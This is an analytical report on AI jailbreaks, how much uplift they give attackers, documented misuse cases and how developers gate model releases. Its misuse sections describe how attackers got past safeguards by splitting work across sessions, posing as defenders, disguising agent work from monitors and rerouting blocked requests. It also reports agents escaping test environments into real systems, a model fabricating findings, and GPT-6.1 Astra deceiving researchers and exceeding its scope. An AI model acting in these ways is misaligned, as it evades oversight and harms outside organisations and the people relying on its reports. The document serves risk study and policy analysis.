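The evidence that strong models keep their abilities comes mostly from harmless multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues assume the results carry over to harmful requests. In half of their prompting strategies, a second message listed the possible answers in plain language, so a model could sometimes have worked out the answer without fully decoding the question. Someone asking for help with a weapon would have no such list. The researchers also chose the best prompting strategy after marking the answers. An attacker often couldn't do that, but could practise on harmless questions first.

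The researchers tested only Claude models, which their employer makes. They expect the trend to hold for other companies' models, but the study provides no direct evidence of this.

Small losses in accuracy could matter more on longer tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, and jailbreaking lowers the model's chance of getting each step right from 95% to 90%. If the steps are independent and the model can't correct its mistakes, its chance of completing the whole task falls from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to 35% (0.90¹⁰). That is a relative loss of about 42%, compared with about 5% on each step.

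In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues did find that jailbreaks reduced performance much more on longer tasks. They gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40.0% on average, with reductions ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Even Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced performance far more than it had on single questions, but the researchers attribute this to the way they adapted it, which interfered with the task instructions.

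The 40% figure is hard to interpret. For the jailbreaks that used a code, the researchers told the agent to disguise all its work, because a monitor would otherwise notice what it was doing. The agent complied in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its messages, depending on the jailbreak, so a real monitor might have stopped many of these attempts. But an attacker who adapted the jailbreaks more carefully might have preserved more of the agent's ability.

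OpenAI found that jailbreaking barely reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on long cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.6% of the CyberGym tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, a relative drop of about 0.7%. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks also "appeared to preserve" the model's performance on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

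The two companies' results are compatible. OpenAI reports one jailbreak that it selected after a very large search, while Zhu and colleagues averaged results across nine jailbreaks, most of them designed for single questions. The subjects also differ, and an agent working on software can often run its code, see that it failed and try again. OpenAI's result shows that a long task doesn't necessarily carry a high jailbreak tax, but it is weak evidence about long tasks in biology.

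A jailbreak with a low tax can still fail against the finished product. OpenAI's strengthened safeguards stopped this jailbreak on every CyberGym task, even though it had left the model's skill almost intact. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, but that claim doesn't cover how well Astra performs once a jailbreak succeeds.

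## What does a jailbreak give an attacker that other tools do not?

A jailbreak helps an attacker only if the unblocked model is better than whatever else the attacker could use. Researchers call this improvement uplift, and its size depends on which alternative the model is compared with. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of carrying out a plan with a search engine and textbooks, 25% with a free open-weight model, and 30% with a jailbroken commercial model. AI adds 20 percentage points in total, but the jailbreak adds only five, because the attacker could have gotten the other 15 from the open-weight model.

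Let *J* be the attacker's chance of success with the jailbroken model, and *B* the chance with the best combination of everything else. The jailbreak then contributes

*J* − *B*.

The jailbreak tax and the risk of a ban both lower *J*. *B* covers search engines, textbooks, hacking software that anyone can download, weaker or less protected models, open-weight models, and the attacker's own skill. It also covers whatever the same commercial model will do without a jailbreak. Anthropic relied on a comparison with weaker models when it called the finding behind Fable 5's suspension minor.

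Hardly anyone has measured both numbers. Reports of real misuse describe what attackers did with a model but can't show how well the attackers would have done without it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. The operators used two tricks that were already well known. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into technical tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to different copies of Claude.

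The operators ran Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and connected it to ordinary security software. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group broke into a handful of its roughly 30 targets.

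Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. This slowed the operators down because they had to check everything it claimed. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

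Several outsiders doubted the account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that other defenders could look for, and that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a marketing stunt. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to believe and said that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, called the attacks themselves trivial but thought an AI doing most of the coordination was new and worrying.

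Mitrokotsa's objection matters most for uplift. The 80% to 90% figure is the model's share of the campaign's work, not an estimate of uplift, which Anthropic did not publish. Cutting people's share to between 10% and 20% would let the same staff attack five to ten times as many targets if they would otherwise have done all the work by hand. But the campaign relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that already automate some of this work, and state-backed groups have used automation for years.

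### Misuse in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The accounts come from Anthropic's own investigations, and outsiders can check only some of them. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, so all the hacking cases involve less capable models.

In the clearest case of bypassed safeguards, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them. The group hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions so that none revealed the whole project. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence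 that the group fielded a working weapon. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so the ban could not disable it.

Many of the hackers in the report used stolen access to Claude. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist reached Claude entirely through API keys (the credentials that customers' software uses to access the model) stolen from Anthropic's customers. A stolen key lets an attacker use the model for free and makes the activity look like the customer's, but it doesn't stop the model from refusing. Anthropic says little about how these hackers got past refusals, or whether they needed to, so the cases are better evidence of what criminals get from Claude than of what they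 get from jailbreaks.

Two of the biology cases show what people do when a safeguard holds. In one, a platform sold access to Claude to researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. After Claude's classifier blocked a request about making a virus more transmissible, Anthropic investigated and found that the platform's developer had built software to send such requests to a competitor's model. In the other, classifiers on the stronger models limited a bird flu researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help, much less than a more capable model would have. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

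A third researcher, without using a jailbreak, had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, but knowing how a virus evades the immune system could also help someone strengthen one. Help like this belongs in *B* because anyone with an account and a plausible purpose can get it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which is closer to what GTG-1002 did. The share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

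The researchers take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. That may be true, but the score combines the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely damage, so it can rise without any change in uplift. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Most importantly, the data include no comparison group of attackers who worked without AI.

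### A trial in a biology laboratory

A randomised trial can supply that missing comparison. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks of daily four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a modified adeno-associated virus, a type used in gene therapy.

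The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet, including search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, but no AI. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants didn't have to jailbreak the classifiers, so the trial measured roughly what a novice would gain from an attack that removed them without any effort. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

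The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

On individual tasks the AI group usually did a little better. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, which would raise a 10% chance of success to about 14%. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes 1, or no uplift.

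The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on the full sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The participants' records show that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices were unlikely to notice. This may be why the models helped so little. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

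The trial ended in August 2025, and its results are much weaker evidence about current models. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly all of Zhu and colleagues' gene-cloning questions correctly, so newer models may no longer make the errors that held people back in the DNA task. High exam scores might still not lead to success in the lab, which was the trial's main lesson. But people are getting more practice with AI, and developers are building specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

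The result also applies only to novices. The same model might help a trained virologist more, because a virologist could spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question. But novices outside the study would face obstacles that the participants didn't, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

Instead of jailbreaking a commercial model, an attacker can download an open-weight one and often train its refusals away. Even the training may be unnecessary. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyberattack tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the researchers got past this by asking again a few times.

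No provider can monitor a private copy of an open-weight model, ban its user or withdraw it. The attacker also doesn't have to worry that a jailbreak will stop working halfway through a project. The main disadvantage is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, a gap researchers usually express as a lag in months.

| What researchers measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
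|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | The most capable since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short cyber tasks (AI Security Institute, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AI Security Institute, July 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AI Security Institute, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber capability index (Epoch AI, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

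The general figure comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, based on a comparison with private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for.

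The July cyber figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even at release, so the overall range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks. However, the researchers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the results may overstate how far behind those models are.

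Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate, a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Its tests differ from the institute's, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attempt at one of the institute's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

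### Do jailbreaks matter if similar models are free?

Some commentators think restricting the best closed models is now largely pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that freely available models have caught up enough for organisations to assume that attackers will have powerful AI. By this reasoning, a jailbreak adds little because an attacker can get similar help from a model that nobody monitors.

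The GTG-1002 campaign, for example, took place before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and by June 2026 GLM-5.2 could match Opus 4.5 on the institute's simulated attack. A similar group could probably now run much the same operation on a free model, and no AI company would be able to notice. Writing and disguising malware, the most common use among the banned accounts, probably doesn't require the best closed models either.

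The opposing view is that jailbreaks matter most when a closed model is well ahead of open-weight ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the AI Security Institute had seen. The open-weight models it tested in July matched only models from before those jumps. The institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of the latest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

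In the example at the start of this section, the jailbreak added five points. If a new closed model raised *J* from 30% to 70% and open-weight models stayed at 25%, the jailbreak would add 45 points until open-weight models caught up. Defenders would benefit from that delay only if attackers couldn't jailbreak the closed model during it. Such gaps recur because developers of closed models keep moving ahead of open-weight models.

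Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the security testing company XBOW said GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier. People who think restrictions are futile can point out that the delay was only six months, but supporters can answer that defenders had that time.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different tasks. The first is more convincing for routine cybercrime, where older capabilities are enough. For work such as building browser exploits, where Mythos 5 far outperformed Opus 4.8, the second is more convincing, but only if the jailbreak keeps working through the whole task. The question is open for biology, because the institute warns against applying its cyber results to other subjects.

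Attackers' choices hint that closed models offer them something other tools don't. One criminal group in Anthropic's 2026 report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, so it evidently thought the newest closed model was worth the effort. A Chinese military researcher used Claude alongside a model running on a private network. But some people may prefer Claude out of habit or convenience, and Anthropic can't see attackers who use only open-weight models.

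Better evidence would come from a trial with three groups, one using the internet alone, one adding the best open-weight model, and one adding the best closed model without its safeguards. The difference between the last two groups would show the most that a jailbreak could add. Hong and colleagues had no open-weight group. A new trial with equally hard tasks would need many more participants than theirs, about 350 per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in completion from 6% to 12%. Cybersecurity researchers can make this comparison more cheaply by giving the same simulated attacks to an open-weight model and a jailbroken closed one, preferably on networks with active defenders, which the institute's simulations lacked.

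Developers could also track what attackers do after being blocked. The jailbreak added little if blocked groups switch to open-weight models and break into just as many organisations, but a lot if they become slower or give up on their harder targets. Anthropic cannot track most attackers after it bans them, so this would require records from other AI companies and from the victims.

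## How do developers decide how much capability to release, and to whom?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, after OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had released their own copy of about the same size. OpenAI couldn't take back a version once people had downloaded it, so its main choice was how long to wait before releasing each one. Developers who keep a model on their own servers can also filter requests, give some users more capability than others, or withdraw the model.

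### Weighing a release

A developer has to weigh what legitimate users would gain against the harm that misuse would do. It also has to consider how likely its safeguards are to fail, and whether it could undo the release. In a simple version of the decision, let *B* be the monthly benefit to legitimate users, *s* the share of that benefit lost because safeguards block harmless work, *p* the chance that the safeguards fail, *h* the monthly harm once they do, and *t* the number of months until the developer stops it. The expected value of releasing the model for a year is

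12 × (1 − *s*) × *B* − *p* × *h* × *t*.

Suppose *B* is 10, *s* is 5%, *p* is 20% and *h* is 100. If the developer hosts the model and can fix or withdraw it within two weeks, *t* is 0.5 and the release is worth 114 − 10 = 104. If it publishes the parameters, nothing stops the harm that year, so *t* is 12 and the release is worth 114 − 240 = −126. Publishing would also raise *p*, because users could remove the safeguards themselves.

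Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence, especially *p* and *h*. The harm should include only what the model adds beyond what an attacker could do with other tools. The formula also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. For example, a hospital hit by ransomware may never have used the model.

The main options differ in who gets the capability and whether the developer can change its mind.

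| Option | Example from 2026 | Who can use the risky capability | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Claude Opus 4.6, which had no blocking filters for cybersecurity | Every customer | Yes, for future requests |
| Filtered release | Claude Fable 5 | Nobody, if the filters work | Yes, for future requests |
| Trusted access | Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted users | Yes, one customer at a time |
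| Internal use | GPT-6 Astra before September | The developer's own staff | Yes, but accidents can affect outsiders |
| Open weights | Kimi K3 | Anyone with enough computing power | No |

A model can breach outside systems even when its developer is only using it internally. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, according to News Anyway. Two of those organisations hadn't noticed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accordingly called for stronger safeguards at every stage of training, not only at release.

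Developers can also sell the results of a capability without giving customers direct access to it. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code with a Mythos model and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use it, including those Anthropic hasn't vetted for direct access to Mythos.

### Capability thresholds

Companies try to make these decisions less arbitrary by committing in advance to specific safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability. OpenAI does this through its Preparedness Framework, which dates to December 2023 and determines the safeguards it needs before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework rates a model High if it amplifies existing threats and Critical if it opens up new routes to severe harm.

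In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, as OpenAI defines them:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows how the company applies the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra target a hardened browser, and it produced an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone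 opened a web page.

The Critical rating required OpenAI to guard against malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself, during development as well as after release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, and its refusal rate on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5%, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It judged that these measures reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. A model rated Critical can therefore be released if OpenAI decides that its safeguards meet a higher standard.

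Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the model they share above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

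The policy also covers automated AI research and the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from such behaviour from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in its cyber tests. The system card covers cybersecurity misuse in a separate chapter, outside the policy's evaluations, although such misuse accounts for much of the difference between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's best-known release decisions are therefore hard to trace to a published threshold, unlike those for Astra.

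### The dispute over Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised in its policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

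The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone loses ground to less careful ones without making anyone safer. The argument against it is that the new wording frees a company from its pledge when rivals are close behind, which is when it feels the most pressure to cut corners. The disagreement depends largely on whether one company's pause would lead others to slow down, and there has been little chance to test this.

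On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary delay of at least six weeks to the company's next frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a delay to the release, while HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January. According to HuffPost Greece, Amodei called the decision a precaution, not a response to a particular incident, and said he might extend the delay. This is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down without a binding pledge, but six weeks is short, and a company can end a voluntary delay at any time.

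### The decisions of 2026

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that maintain important software, so that defenders would have time to find and fix flaws. The roughly 50 members included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In early June, Anthropic added 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. It wrote at the time that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

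A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called the new safeguards robust enough. This can be reconciled with its earlier statement, in which it described the difficulty of making safeguards both strong and precise. Anthropic gave up much of the precision, and admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Another partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no help with harmful cyber requests made in a single message. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them so slow and difficult that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

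Anthropic launched Fable 5 and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, on the same day. For selected biology researchers, it planned a version that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber ones, so researchers trusted with biology wouldn't automatically get help with hacking. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for misuse. Three days after the launch, both models went offline because of US export controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

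On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It held back parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its controls, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

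OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but never released it to the public. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Filters against misuse can't solve this problem, because the user may have asked for nothing harmful.

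OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday work that costs a quarter as much per token. OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and Astra is also OpenAI's first public model to reach High for its ability to speed up AI development. The release came eleven weeks after OpenAI first gave any model a Critical rating, and ordinary ChatGPT subscribers can use both models. The rating now seems to determine how closely OpenAI filters and monitors a model more than how many people can use it.

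Anthropic has kept its two-version approach, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November after tests by the UK AI Security Institute and two other outside organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic also limited the model's gains during training in some skills that could accelerate AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Unlike a filter, this limit remains in place after a jailbreak, and it applies to trusted users too.

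### Four classes of cyber use

Anthropic decides what to filter in Fable 5 by sorting requests into four classes, listed earlier, based on how much a request helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Class | Examples | Anthropic's reasoning | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the possible harm is very high | Block everything |
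| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), developing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Security professionals do this daily, but it imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Mostly serves defence | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
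| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

Some entries are judgement calls. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, but prohibits it because the technique is so common in real attacks.

How risky Anthropic considers a request to find flaws depends on what other models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a flaw, Anthropic wants to block the search. Once several widely available models can find it, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to fix it. The same request can therefore move from high risk to low risk as other models improve. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic went further and allowed all users to look for flaws in source code.

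### Moving the boundary

A wider safety margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks. A service receives 100,000 requests about cybersecurity, 100 of which are harmful, and the developer can choose among three cutoff scores for blocking requests.

| Block scores above | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
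|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 200 |
| 50 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 10,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. Moving the boundary from 80 to 50 stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 1,800 more harmless ones, or 90 for each additional harmful request stopped. Moving it from 50 to 20 stops only eight more harmful requests and blocks another 8,000 harmless ones, or 1,000 for each. The second move is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request does at least 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That is probably true of requests for help with taking down a power grid, but not of requests for a crude phishing email.

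A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a disguise lowers a request's score by 40 points, a request that would have scored 85 scores 45, which gets it past a boundary at 50 but not one at 20.

Fable 5's fallback makes a wide margin easier to justify, because a blocked user of the Claude app still gets an answer from a good model. Before June, that user could only have used the weaker model. Someone who loses Fable 5 for a few requests is better off than if Anthropic had waited to release it until its filters were more precise, though people whose whole job is cybersecurity gain little from this.

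Developers can partly avoid the trade-off with a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, despite having a wider margin. But Anthropic also began allowing everyone to search source code for flaws, so some of the drop in blocked requests probably came from that change rather than from a more accurate classifier.

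### How often harmless work gets blocked

At launch, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this includes requests Anthropic meant to block, so it is an upper limit on disruption, not a false positive rate. Later figures give only relative reductions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity for some users. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 overall, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

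If the two cybersecurity figures measured the same thing for the same users, the combined effect would be

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

or 84% fewer blocks than before Fable 5.1. They may not be comparable, however. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which would make this a real improvement in the classifiers. That claim matters as much as the drop in blocks, since a company can always reduce blocks by letting more harm through.

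Security specialists probably lose the most. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic's published list puts incident response in the benign class. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) that its general models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". The four classes are therefore a better description of what Anthropic wants the classifiers to do than of what they did.

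The interventions can also hurt Anthropic's business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If a defender switches to a less protected model for this reason, the defender loses some capability and Anthropic loses a customer, with no gain in safety.

OpenAI expected similar problems with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but through the API the task stops. OpenAI hasn't published a rate comparable to Anthropic's 5%.

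### Trusted access

Vetting is meant to help the people most hurt by a wide margin. An application form, an employer and a signed contract provide some of the context that a classifier can't get from the text of a request. In October 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes. Anthropic tested each level of access by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each.

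| Access | What it adds | Who can get it | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Nothing | Anyone | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, small firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks | Organisations only | 0 of 50 | 34 |
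| Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | A few organisations, vetted with the US government | Not reported | 67.6%, based on the model without safeguards |

The 67.6% comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Red Team users completed 68% of the attempts, so the classifiers no longer held the model back on these tasks. Anthropic still blocks some of these users' actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware. Otherwise it relies on choosing the right organisations, monitoring what they do, and trusting them to keep their accounts secure. A criminal who stole a Red Team account could do most of this work without a jailbreak.

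The test also covered only multi-stage cyber operations, so the 46 blocks out of 50 suggest that Defense Access mostly stops users from carrying out attacks. The test didn't measure how often someone with Defense Access can finish an ordinary malware investigation without interruption, which is what applicants will want to know.

The clearest sign of a benefit is the number of flaws found. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total were critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners' figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But the count doesn't show how many of the flaws a weaker model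 would have found, or how many the partners have fixed.

### Objections to letting companies decide

Vetting tends to favour large organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before the October programme. It also notes that selective access lets the companies make money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly. A small security firm that fails to get access may lose business to one that gets it, regardless of skill.

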